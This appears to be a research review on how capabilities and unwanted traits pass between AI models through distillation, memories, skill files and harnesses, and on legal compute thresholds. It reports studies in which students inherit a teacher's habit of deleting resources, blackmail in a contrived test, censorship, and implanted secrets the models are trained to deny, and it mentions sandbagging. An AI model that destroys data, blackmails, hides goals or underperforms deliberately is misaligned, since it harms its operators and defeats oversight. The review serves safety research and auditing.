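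In *Agent Memory Distillation*, Kim, Kim and Hwang (2026) gave small agents memories made from GPT-5-mini's successful trajectories. Before a task, the agent receives a general plan and worked examples of its parts. If it calls a tool incorrectly, it also receives an example of a correct call.

One task was to read a note about a shared trip, then pay or request the right amount from each person. Without memories, Qwen3-4B called a payment function that did not exist, then reread the same documentation 31 times until it ran out of steps. With the teacher's plan, which started with looking up each person in the contacts, it completed all eight transactions.

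In the main experiment, the memories raised Qwen3-4B's score from 14.9% to 49.4% on AppWorld, the test of everyday applications that Kopiczko and colleagues used for distillation. However, some of those memories came from tasks in the test. When Kim and colleagues made the memories from 70% of the tasks and tested the agent on the rest, its score rose from 16.1% to 41.1%. This is the better estimate, though it is based on fewer than 60 tasks. In the same check on two other tests of tool use, scores rose from 16.1% to 30.7% and from 16.7% to 22.9%.

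This experiment provides stronger evidence than SKILL-KD that the gain comes from the teacher. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B reached only 16.1% with memories of its own attempts, barely better than with no memories. It had solved too few tasks to produce many useful memories.

For a defender, memories and skill files have one advantage over adapters. Their text has to pass through the agent's prompt, so a company that logs complete prompts will have a copy of it. A log of only the agent's actions would miss it.

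### Tools and harnesses

A tool can reduce how much reasoning a weaker agent has to do, because the difficult part is already in the code. Luo and colleagues describe systems in which a capable model writes a function once and a cheaper model calls it from then on. They also point out that a function can pass all its tests and still fail in use if the cheaper model calls it with the wrong kind of input.

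A stronger model can also improve the harness. *StarHarness* (2026) reports results for harnesses developed with GPT-5.4 and then used unchanged with other models. GPT-5.4-mini improved on all three tests of business and IT work, and scored higher on each with the new harness than the larger GPT-5.4 did without it.

| Test | GPT-5.4-mini, original harness | GPT-5.4-mini, new harness | GPT-5.4, original harness |
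|---|---|---|---|
| ITBench | 33.1% | 79.4% | 40.0% |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 13.6% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| AutomationBench | 29.6% | 70.0% | 57.1% |

These scores cover each test in full, possibly including tasks that helped to shape the harness, so the gains on unfamiliar work may be smaller. *AutoSaddler* (2026) reports more modest gains on separate test tasks. A harness that Claude Opus 4.6 had optimised raised the score of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 from 30.0% to 35.6%. Harnesses from two competing methods, also optimised with Opus, raised it by less than two percentage points.

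A better harness may only help a model use abilities it already has. One way to check is to give the model many attempts and count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) applied this check to an optimised harness on three new kinds of classification task. The harness gave small gains on two of them with one attempt, but these became losses with two. With 64 attempts, the model scored 6 to 11 points lower on all three than with the basic harness. The optimised harness made some correct answers more likely on the first try but stopped the model from finding others. A deployed agent often gets only one attempt, so a first-try gain matters to its operator even if the model has learned nothing new.

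### When the weaker agent cannot use the help

Several of these studies include agents that gained nothing from the material or did worse with it. In *Skill Transfer* (2026), weak agents did worse with the original skill files than with none in six of eight set-ups. Rewriting the files to suit each agent gave the best result in all eight. On spreadsheet tasks, GPT-4.1-mini scored 15.5% with no skill file, 25.5% with the original and 48.5% with the rewritten one. As with training data, a skill file that seems to add nothing may work once someone rewrites it.

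Kim and colleagues found that format mattered just as much for memories. When they replaced the code in their worked examples with plain English descriptions, Qwen3-4B's score on AppWorld fell from 49.4% to 23.2%. Retrieving five worked examples for each part of a task instead of one lowered the score to 33.3%, probably because the extra examples were less relevant. A smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, reached only 21.4% with the full set of memories. The weakest model in SkillsBench also gained the least, rising from 16.0% to 20.1%.

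A weaker model's advice can also hold back a stronger agent. *WikiSkill* (2026) describes skill files from a four-billion-parameter model that recommended workarounds such as writing Python commands on a single line. The workarounds helped the small model avoid errors, but they stopped Gemini 3.5 Flash from writing complete scripts, which it could otherwise have done.

An agent that cannot follow a skill file today might be able to after a small change elsewhere. Luo and colleagues give a way to measure this, by testing all four combinations of the old and new versions of two parts. Suppose the company's coding agent solves 20% of multi-file tasks. A skill file alone raises this to 22%, because the agent keeps losing track of the instructions. An adapter that improves its instruction following raises it to 30%. With both, the agent solves 55%. The interaction between them is

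(55 − 30) − (22 − 20) = 23 points

These invented figures illustrate what separate tests could miss. Someone who tested the two additions separately and added the gains would expect a score of 32%.

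## Do unwanted behaviours travel along with the capability?

The engineer in the running example wanted a stronger model's skill at multi-file changes. If that model also tends to delete files it could have archived, the company's agent may pick up the tendency from the same data. In several experiments, student models picked up a behaviour from their teacher even after researchers had removed every example of it they could find. How much they picked up depended on the behaviour, the pair of models and, to a surprising degree, chance.

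Some traits are easy to see in training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal habit through several of the company's models. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards for metaphors with creatures in them. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit spread to responses without that personality, and OpenAI later found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It describes a feedback loop in which one model's outputs become training examples that strengthen the habit. A search for the words was enough to find these examples, and OpenAI filtered them out.

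### How can a list of numbers carry a preference?

A trait can also pass through data that shows no sign of it, an effect named in *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025). The researchers told a teacher model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They threw away any answer that was not a plain list in a strict format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. This student named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than it had before fine-tuning.

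Training on thousands of number lists might change a model's favourite animal for some unrelated reason, so the researchers also trained a control student on numbers from the same model without the owl prompt. *Nature* published the work in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), with GPT-4.1, students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control.

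Cloud and colleagues got the same kind of result with a misaligned teacher, one inclined to give harmful answers. In one version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on maths problems, and the researchers kept only the reasoning that reached the correct answer and contained nothing misaligned. The student still became misaligned, while students of ordinary teachers did not.

They then looked for signs of the trait that the filters might have missed. They asked language models to classify the data, put examples of it into a model's prompt to see whether the trait would appear without training, and read many examples themselves. None of this reliably revealed the trait. The data also lost its effect when the student had a different base model. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano changed the preferences of GPT-4.1 nano but not those of Qwen2.5. Both findings suggest that the numbers contain patterns specific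 to one model rather than a hidden message that any reader could decode. Data from GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect the other model, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint. The abstract of the *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, limits the effect to base models that are the same or "behaviourally matched".

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), an independent team at the University of Zurich, have since confirmed the effect in open-weight models but found it uneven. Their paper, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, extended the experiment to actors, politicians and chess moves. In the most extreme case, Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers after training on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher, compared with 0.06% for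 the control. But Qwen students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. The effect was weaker in Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B, and the researchers do not know why Ministral was less affected.

### Why a training step moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student and a teacher started from the same weights, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever those outputs are about. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives the core of the argument in two equations.

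Let both models start with weights θ₀, and let the teacher's own training change its weights by a small amount Δ. The student still has the weights θ₀. Let J be a table showing how much each output on the training data changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One training step that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by

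δ = η JᵀJΔ

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. To check whether δ points the same way as Δ, multiply them together weight by weight and add up the results:

Δ · δ = η ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

The right-hand side is a squared length, so it is never negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's change does not affect these outputs. If the teacher gained its trait from a small training step of its own, Δ is the direction that strengthens the trait, so the student's step strengthens it too.

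Suppose a model has two weights, and its preference for owls depends mainly on the second. The teacher's training changes the weights by (0.1, 0.3). The student trains on a single output, one number from a list. This number rises by 1 for each unit of the first weight and by 2 for each unit of the second, so the teacher's output is higher than the student's by 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.7. With η = 0.1, the student's weights change by 0.1 × 0.7 × (1, 2) = (0.07, 0.14). The student's second weight has moved almost halfway to the teacher's, though the training data contained only a number.

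A student with a different base would have a different table J. If its output rose by 1 with the first weight but fell by 2 with the second, the same gap of 0.7 would change its weights by (0.07, −0.14), moving the second weight away from the teacher's. Its outputs would also differ from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to owls, and training would adjust the weights to reduce those differences as well.

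The theorem covers one small step, but real training takes thousands. After the first step, the student's parameters and J have both changed, so the next step is not guaranteed to point the same way. Zhang and Chen found that in small networks, transfer grew as the teacher moved further from the shared starting point, then declined once it had moved too far.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) followed the whole process in a small classifier of handwritten digits, which had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same initial weights but learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. Although it never trained on digits, it classified 55% of them correctly, compared with about 10% for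 guessing.

At each step, the researchers compared the direction of the student's training with the direction that would improve its digit recognition. The two agreed on 78% of steps, but only weakly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 (1 would mean the same direction). When the researchers removed this shared component from every step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the three spare outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that the mechanism in the theorem can persist through a full training run. However, removing the component requires knowing which trait to remove.

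### How much passes between different models?

A fleet operator would like to rule out subliminal learning by choosing a teacher from another family. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how far that works. They used families of small open models whose developers had varied one factor at a time, such as the random starting weights or the order of the training data. They trained thousands of students on number lists and counted those that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

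| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The counts in every row are well above chance, so a shared base is not strictly necessary, but the effect is much larger with one. Using a different family gives an operator real but incomplete protection against this route, since a few students in the third row gained far more than the median, up to 61 points.

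The same study found transfer in on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher contributes only probabilities. The researchers screened the text for the animal and related words. Training on the teacher's probabilities transferred the preference more consistently than training on number lists, and with less training. Part of the signal lay in the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names that never appeared in the text, so a company that filtered the text would miss it. Removing those names from the loss greatly reduced the transfer.

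Researchers disagree about whether the effect occurs under full fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that it failed to appear in three fully fine-tuned models of seven to eight billion parameters, and describes it as emerging mainly in LoRA training. Tang, Anand and Paulo also saw it under full fine-tuning, in a model of only 160 million parameters. Until someone settles this at larger scale, operators shouldn't rely on full fine-tuning as a safeguard.

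### What happens when the teacher is an agent that deletes things?

Dang and colleagues, who defined deletion propensity, asked whether an agent's dangerous habit can pass from one model to another, as a harmless preference for a favourite animal does.

The researchers made the teacher by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right answer. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as reading files or producing reports. The researchers discarded every plan that contained a word like "delete", "purge" or "wipe", or that named a destructive tool. They trained a copy of the original Llama model on the remaining plans and gave it 100 ambiguous tasks in which it could destroy something but had no need to.

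The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. That figure is the average of three training runs that differed only in their random seed, with rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. Depending on the seed, a company that trained only one student could see a modest problem or get an agent that chose a destructive action first in most trials.

Part of the 35.5% comes from the style of the teacher's plans rather than from its habit. The plans were terse and went straight to a single action, and a student that copies this style will sometimes start with a destructive one. To measure this effect, Dang and colleagues trained a second teacher on the same 150 tasks but replaced every destructive tool with a reversible one. That teacher's student, the format-matched control, chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials. The student of a teacher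 trained on random harmless tasks did so in 16.4%.

These agents only stated what they would do. In a more realistic version, the tools actually ran. The agent could look up files and policies as often as it liked within eight turns, and an episode counted as destructive if at least one resource was permanently lost.

| Agent | Chose a destructive action first | Episodes ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|
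| Original model | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Format-matched control | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 24.9% | 33.9% |

When the agents could investigate first, both controls made first choices close to the original model's. The difference between 33.9% and 11.2% is therefore the best estimate of how much the habit itself contributed to the damage.

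The transfer also occurred between different models, but it was weaker. Qwen students given the Llama teacher's plans had a destructive rate of 25.5%, against 16.2% for the unmodified Qwen model. The evidence for this pair is weak, because one of the three students had a rate of 3.6%, well below that of the unmodified model. The transfer also occurred in larger models. With Qwen2.5 as both teacher and student, the rate rose from 3.8% to 33.1% at 14 billion parameters and from 6.6% to 22.8% at 32 billion.

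Two other tests gave weak or negative results. On the command-line benchmark TerminalBench, the habit being tested was giving every user full access to a file. The student's first permission command did this in 2 of the 26 tasks where it changed permissions, and the original model never did it. Dang and colleagues ran this evaluation only once and say they cannot distinguish the result from noise. They also trained a teacher to be destructive only when a certain phrase appeared. The teacher learned the rule, but its students showed no sign of it. That is mildly reassuring about hidden triggers, although only half of this teacher's training examples showed destructive behaviour, so it may have had a weaker habit to pass on.

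Ordinary capability tests would not have caught the main result. The student scored 73.2% on GSM8K, against 70.4% for the original model, and 65.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 68.4%. A behavioural test with only one harmless alternative also shows a difference that is easy to overlook, with the original model choosing destruction 77.2% of the time and the student 82.7%. With five alternatives, the figures were 9.2% and 49.9%. When the prompt forbade destruction, students nearly always complied, choosing it 0 to 3% of the time in all but one case, where the rate was 14.1%.

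The teacher in this experiment was no more capable than the student, so the student gained a habit but no new skill. The experiment shows that distillation can transfer a dangerous habit through filtered data, but not how strongly the habit would transfer when the same data also teaches the student a new skill.

### Why does removing the bad examples not work?

Dang and colleagues checked whether their word filter had been too crude. They added a language model as an auditor and told it to flag anything that hinted at destruction, even when unsure. In a small trial, it caught all five destructive plans that the word filter would have missed. In the filtered data, it flagged one plan out of 1,200. After they removed that plan and trained again, the average destructive rate was 41.8%, no lower than before.

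They could not find out what passed the habit to the students. The deleting teacher's plans differed obviously from the original model's in style, with 9 to 14 words per plan instead of about 65. But the control teachers wrote the same way, and their students behaved normally when the tools ran. The actions in the filtered plans were, if anything, milder than those in the control plans, so a student that copied them would have become more cautious.

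The filter itself is one possible cause. It removed between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans and almost none of the controls', and for many of the safe tasks no plan survived. The set of remaining tasks may therefore have carried information about the teacher, even though each plan was innocent. *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026) shows that choosing which random numbers to leave out of training can change a model's favourite animal, even with no teacher. Selection can't be the whole explanation for the agents, however, because the habit still passed with the larger Qwen models, where the filter kept most of the data.

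Filters also fail in ordinary development. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examines three traits of Gemini models. The first is negative emotion, which the researchers measured by repeatedly telling the model that it was wrong. The second is date confusion, where the model doubts that the year is really 2026. The third is blackmail, which occurs in a contrived test where an agent handling a company's email finds compromising information about someone. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, varying only which model wrote the answers. The student showed date confusion and blackmail when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they were Olmo's original answers, which came from two other companies' models. Changing the source of the answers had little effect on negative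 emotion.

They then tried to remove blackmail by dropping the 540 prompts that involved role-play, and date confusion by dropping the 734 that mentioned a date. Neither had much effect. Keeping those prompts but replacing their answers with those from Olmo's data removed the trait in both cases.

Arthur Conmy reproduced the blackmail result with open models in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*. The teacher was Gemma 4, which blackmails in nearly every trial, and the student was a Nemotron model from Nvidia that rarely does. Of the 20,000 training prompts, 844 involved role-play.

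| Training data | Student's blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None (original student) | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| Role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Role-play prompts kept, with answers from a Qwen model | 8.7% |

A likely reason is that deleting examples leaves the student with no guidance for that kind of situation, so it extends what it learned from the teacher's other answers. Adding good answers provides that guidance. Conmy saw the same pattern with political censorship. A Llama student of a Qwen model denied about 35% of documented facts on topics sensitive to the Chinese government, up from about 1%, even though Conmy had removed the only 4 relevant examples a classifier found among 20,000. Adding 660 questions on these topics with honest answers reduced the rate to about 5%.

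The DeepMind team doubts that subliminal learning is responsible, because the two Gemini models started from different weights. The student may have picked up mild versions of the trait that the filter missed, or inferred from the teacher's general manner what kind of assistant it should be. Tang, Anand and Paulo's later results weaken the team's argument, but the transfer they measured between unrelated models was usually small, so a more visible cause seems likelier here. That is bad news for defenders, because patterns that mean something to any reader can pass between model families more easily than patterns peculiar to one model. Not every student was susceptible, though. A nine-billion-parameter Qwen base model that Conmy trained on Gemma's answers blackmailed in at most 1% of trials.

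### Can a student keep the skill and lose the trait?

In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) tried to transfer one without the other. Their teacher was a Qwen model that is better at mathematics than the student, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They told the teacher to love owls, wolves or elephants, and had it answer a mix of everyday requests (60%) and olympiad mathematics problems (40%). They removed every answer that mentioned the animal or seemed to allude to it.

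Ordinary distillation on 16,000 of these answers raised the student's mathematics score to 77%, and the student named the teacher's animal as its favourite 34% of the time. The researchers then changed one thing at a time.

| Training data | Names the teacher's animal | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 answers, used once | 34% | 77% |
| 1,000 answers, used 16 times | 2% | About the same |
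| Questions paraphrased | 22% | 78% |
| Answers paraphrased in chunks | 11% | 73% |
| Answers paraphrased whole | 5% | 53% |

Repeating a small set of answers worked best. With the total amount of training held equal, the preference nearly vanished after 16 passes over 1,000 answers, while the mathematics gain held. The researchers suspect, but have not shown, that the student memorises the particular wording and so learns less from the faint patterns behind it.

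Paraphrasing the answers removed nearly as much of the preference, but it also removed much of the skill. The student did the paraphrasing and often shortened long solutions, losing some of the reasoning it was supposed to learn. Paraphrasing only the questions preserved the skill, because it left the teacher's solutions intact, but it also left most of the preference.

Another method, inoculation prompting, tells the student during training that it already has the unwanted trait, and drops this instruction afterwards. This is meant to tie the trait to the instruction, so that it doesn't become the student's default. The method preserved the mathematics gain and suppressed the preference well when the instruction named the right animal. A general instruction to love animals worked much less well. An operator who doesn't know what is wrong with a teacher cannot write the specific instruction.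 *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) addresses this with STIFLE, a method meant to find and block a transferred trait that nobody has specified in advance.

Liminal training also doesn't require identifying the unwanted trait. It penalises the student, mostly early in training, for departing from the original model's outputs. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the method suppressed a habit of answering in French while keeping much of the gain on grade-school mathematics. In Kitkana and Arora's digit classifier, it only delayed the transfer, and the student still reached 49% accuracy, compared with 55% without the method.

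Whether repeating texts works may also depend on the kind of distillation. In Tang, Anand and Paulo's on-policy experiments, a few hundred distinct texts, each reused many times, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 did. The student had the teacher's full probabilities at every position, so even a small set of texts gave it detailed information about the teacher. A company that distils on-policy should not expect the drop from 34% to 2%.

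The experiment also makes the skill and the trait easier to separate than they would be for an agent. Mathematics answers alone transferred little of the animal preference, so the researchers added the everyday requests to transfer it. As a result, the skill came mainly from the mathematics answers and the trait from the everyday requests. In a coding agent's trajectories, the same steps may teach a model both to fix a bug and to be careless about deleting files. Prasanna and colleagues don't expect this to change their findings, but they did not test it.

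An animal preference is also a weak proxy for misalignment. The test asks for one word, and a student may answer "owl" only because training has made that word more likely, without changing its preferences. Misalignment would affect a model's choices across many situations, though perhaps not all of them, and the model might hide it. The researchers would have preferred to use misaligned teachers, but the ones they made had lost too much mathematical ability to teach it. Their results suggest that simple and complex traits transfer differently. The animal preference passed easily from Qwen to Llama, whereas the more complex traits in their other experiment passed poorly between different base models.

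### What can a student reveal about its teacher?

The other experiment uses this transfer for auditing. If traits pass from a teacher model to its student, an auditor could train a student on a suspect model's outputs and question the student. This would help if the student learned the trait but not the teacher's skill at hiding it.

Prasanna and colleagues used 14 versions of Llama-3.3-70B from AuditBench, a collection of models with implanted secrets, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each model had also been trained to deny its secret. Using these models as teachers, the researchers trained students from the original Llama model on each teacher's answers to ordinary chat requests and the probabilities of its 20 likeliest tokens at each position. When asked directly, the teachers admitted their secrets 22% of the time on average and the students 65%. The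 students' figure uses the saved version from each training run that confessed most often, because some students confessed readily at first and then less as training continued, apparently because they also learned to conceal the secret.

The confessions were mostly genuine. When the researchers repeated the process with a teacher that had no secret, the student almost never admitted to 12 of the 14 traits, and did so in 16.5% of answers for the other two. One teacher becomes more excitable as a conversation goes on, which single answers cannot show, yet its student described this trait in over 80% of its answers. An auditor model that had not been told the secrets identified at least their general topic from three of the students' answers 78% of the time, compared with 38% for the teachers' own answers.

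This could help a defender who has a suspicious model's outputs but can't question the model or has no reason to trust its replies. The defender would need the right student, however. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which shares the teachers' pre-training but not their later training, confessed 63% of the time, almost as often as the main students. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has a different base, confessed only 18% of the time, less often than the teachers themselves. When the teachers had been trained to keep their secrets by a different method, their students confessed only 7% of the time. Students trained on text alone, without the probabilities, also generally confessed less often.

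The engineer's leftover dataset would contain only text. If nobody recorded which model wrote it, the company would also have to guess which base model to train. If the resulting student revealed no unwanted behaviour, that might only be because the company had guessed wrong.

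## Why can per-model evaluations miss the transfer?

A good test of the final agent should catch a transfer by any route, because it measures what the agent can do, wherever the ability came from. If the company in the running example reran its old tests on the fine-tuned agent, it would see the jump in multi-file changes without knowing about the stronger model on the private server. Researchers found most of the gains from distillation, merging and skill files by testing the finished agent.

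This objection is correct but limited, because those researchers knew that they had changed something and usually knew which ability to look for. An operator may know neither. Its evaluation can miss a gain because it was run before the change, covered the model but not the full agent, failed to draw out the ability, or did not test for it. Legal rules seldom fill these gaps, since most depend on how much computing power went into training, and a transfer can need very little.

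### A correct result for a different agent

Suppose the company runs its full tests every six months but fine-tunes the agent every month. Five out of six versions are then deployed without them, and a capability the agent gains just after a test can go unnoticed for nearly six months.

Testing after every change would solve this, but the company has to decide what counts as a change. Comparing weights files is not enough, because adapters, skill files and harnesses leave those files unchanged. Someone who tested the model without them would be testing a different agent from the one the company runs.

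The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* addresses this problem. It is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers of the most advanced models can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to test a model in conditions that match its expected use, with an equivalent harness and tools.

### Abilities that show up only sometimes

An agent may succeed at a task in only a small share of its attempts. Suppose a transfer raises the company's agent from a 0.5% success rate on some dangerous task to 5%. If an evaluator gives it n attempts and the success rate is p, the probability of seeing no success at all is

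(1 − p)ⁿ

With ten attempts, the chance of seeing no successes is 95% before the transfer and 60% after it. More often than not, the evaluator will record zero successes both times and conclude that nothing has changed. The evaluator would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success at the new rate.

A rise in success rate from about 0.5% to 5% might not matter for a single agent that encounters the task once a year, but a fleet that encounters it 1,000 times would succeed about 50 times instead of 5.

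Elicitation means drawing out the most that a model can do. Evaluators can give the agent more attempts, better prompts, better tools or more computing time per answer, or they can fine-tune it. The European Commission's code asks evaluators to be at least as skilled at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model, and to reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Few fleet operators have the staff for this, and an operator that tests with one simple prompt will tend to underestimate what its agents can do.

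### Abilities that nobody thought to test

Organisations usually test models for a fixed list of abilities, and the ability that improved may not be on that list. For example, Xie and colleagues' student model got better at fixing bugs, although its training exercises contained no bug fixes.

Dangerous abilities can also come from data that looks safe. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues found that training on a safeguarded model's harmless answers recovered about 40% of a hazardous-chemistry capability gap (*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, 2026). An operator should still test for dangerous abilities even when a search of the training data finds nothing alarming.

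An operator who knows which model was the teacher can look up what that model does well and add those abilities to the evaluation list. With a dataset of unknown origin, the operator has to guess which abilities to add.

### Why a small training run stays below the legal thresholds

If an operator doesn't test voluntarily, the law might require someone to. Several of the main rules use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which developers have duties. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), compute is attractive because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, and developers can estimate it fairly easily. The Commission also calls it an imperfect proxy for capability.

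For many large language models, a simple formula gives the approximate number of operations:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is there because each weight takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model processes a token. Working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more operations.

Suppose the engineer goes well beyond a few thousand solutions and trains a 32-billion-parameter agent on one million samples of 10,000 tokens each. That makes 10¹⁰ tokens, so

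C ≈ 6 × 3.2×10¹⁰ × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.9×10²¹

California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations, about 52,000 times higher. With 5,000 samples, which is closer to what the engineer used, the run would be about ten million times too small.

The million-sample run would cost about $3,200, not counting the cost of generating the samples. This assumes a price of $3 per chip-hour and, as in the Commission's own worked examples, a high-end H100 chip running at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the run takes about 1,080 chip-hours, or less than six days on eight chips. The distillation experiments described earlier all used fewer than a million samples.

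### Whose computing power counts?

The 1.9×10²¹ operations cover only the fine-tuning. If the base model was trained on 18 trillion tokens, its pre-training took about 3.5×10²⁴ operations, and the fine-tuning adds less than 0.1% to that. The total is still about 29 times smaller than the 10²⁶ threshold. But the teacher's training might have taken 2×10²⁶ operations, which is over the threshold on its own, so whether the fine-tuned model crosses it could depend on whether a law counts the teacher's training.

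*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) and New York's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) both define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Neither law mentions the compute used to train a teacher model.

Both laws also count someone as a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, that much computing power to train the model. On a plain reading, a company that spends $3,200 on fine-tuning someone else's frontier model does not qualify. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) is a little more cautious and advises companies that fine-tune or materially modify frontier models to check whether the law covers them. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) states that the law does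 not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other companies' models.

The EU sets a lower threshold and counts more compute toward it. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk, and the developer must then evaluate the model and reduce the risks. The European Commission wants developers to count nearly all the compute that contributed to such a model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to train each model in a merge and to generate private synthetic data, even samples that were thrown away.

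In the running example, writing the data could easily use more compute than training on it. Suppose the teacher has 100 billion parameters and writes ten million solutions, of which the engineer keeps the best million. Writing takes about two operations per weight for each token, which gives

2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹¹ = 2×10²²

or about ten times the fine-tuning run. Even so, the EU total for this agent would be about 3.5×10²⁴, roughly a third of the threshold.

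Public synthetic data does not count, because the Commission considers that it may be indistinguishable from other public data. The compute used to train a teacher model does not count either. The table compares the main rules.

| Rule | Threshold | Base model's training | Teacher's training | Writing the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, and New York as amended | 10²⁶ operations | Counts towards the total | No mention | No mention |
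| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ operations | Counts towards the total | Does not count | Counts if the data is private |
| EU, modifying another company's model | A third of the original model's compute | Sets the threshold | Does not count | Counts only for systemic-risk models, if the data is private |

None of these totals includes the compute used to train the teacher, although the agent's new ability came from that training. But adding all of it would give an agent that had learned only the teacher's writing style the same total as one that had learned to program from it. Many operators also couldn't add it, because they don't know how much compute the teacher's training used or even which model the teacher was. Compute is therefore a poor measure of inherited ability, whether or not the teacher's is counted.

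### Distilled versions, and versions made by someone else

Under the European Commission's guidelines, the treatment of a new version of a model depends on who makes it. When a developer distils or merges its own model after the main pre-training run, the Commission regards the result as the same model at a later stage of its life, so the developer's duties continue to apply. For a model with systemic risk, these duties include assessing the risks throughout the model's life.

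A company that modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the 32-billion-parameter agent, a third would be about 1.2×10²⁴ operations, or 600 times the compute of the million-sample run. To reach that, the company would have to train the agent on six trillion tokens instead of the ten billion in that run.

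If the company doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies instead. For an ordinary general-purpose model, that is a third of 10²³ operations, only about 17 times the million-sample run. In this example, the fixed threshold is about 35 times lower than the one the company would face if it knew the original compute. That is probably an accident of the rule, but it gives companies a reason to find out where their base model came from.

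The Commission accepts that few modifications now meet the one-third criterion, which it describes as mainly forward-looking. It expects modifications on that scale to change a model significantly, which seems reasonable, but the distillation experiments show that far smaller ones can too. The legal test is still a significant change, with compute as the indicator, and the guidelines call for judging each case individually. A disputed case might well start with technical dialogue. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the EU's AI Office relies mainly on such dialogue with companies and expects to use its formal powers when that is not enough.

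### New York's deleted clause on distillation

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally covered distilled models. It defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of over $100 million, or a model distilled from one of these at a compute cost of over $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. Cooley notes that the amendment removed the distillation clause. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

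The clause would have done little about the engineer's agent even if it had survived. The $3,200 run cost about 1,500 times less than the $5 million threshold. At $3 per chip-hour, $5 million buys about 3×10²⁴ operations, nearly as many as the base model's pre-training used. The act also defined distillation as using a larger model to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities", but many of the students in the experiments remained far behind their teachers. It covered students of the largest models but not students of those students. Its duties fell only on developers that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models.

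The clause would mainly have affected large developers that distil their biggest models into smaller products. Losing it still matters to fleet operators, because those cheaper products are well suited to running many agents. Under the original act, the developer would have had to write a safety protocol for each product and keep detailed records of its tests.

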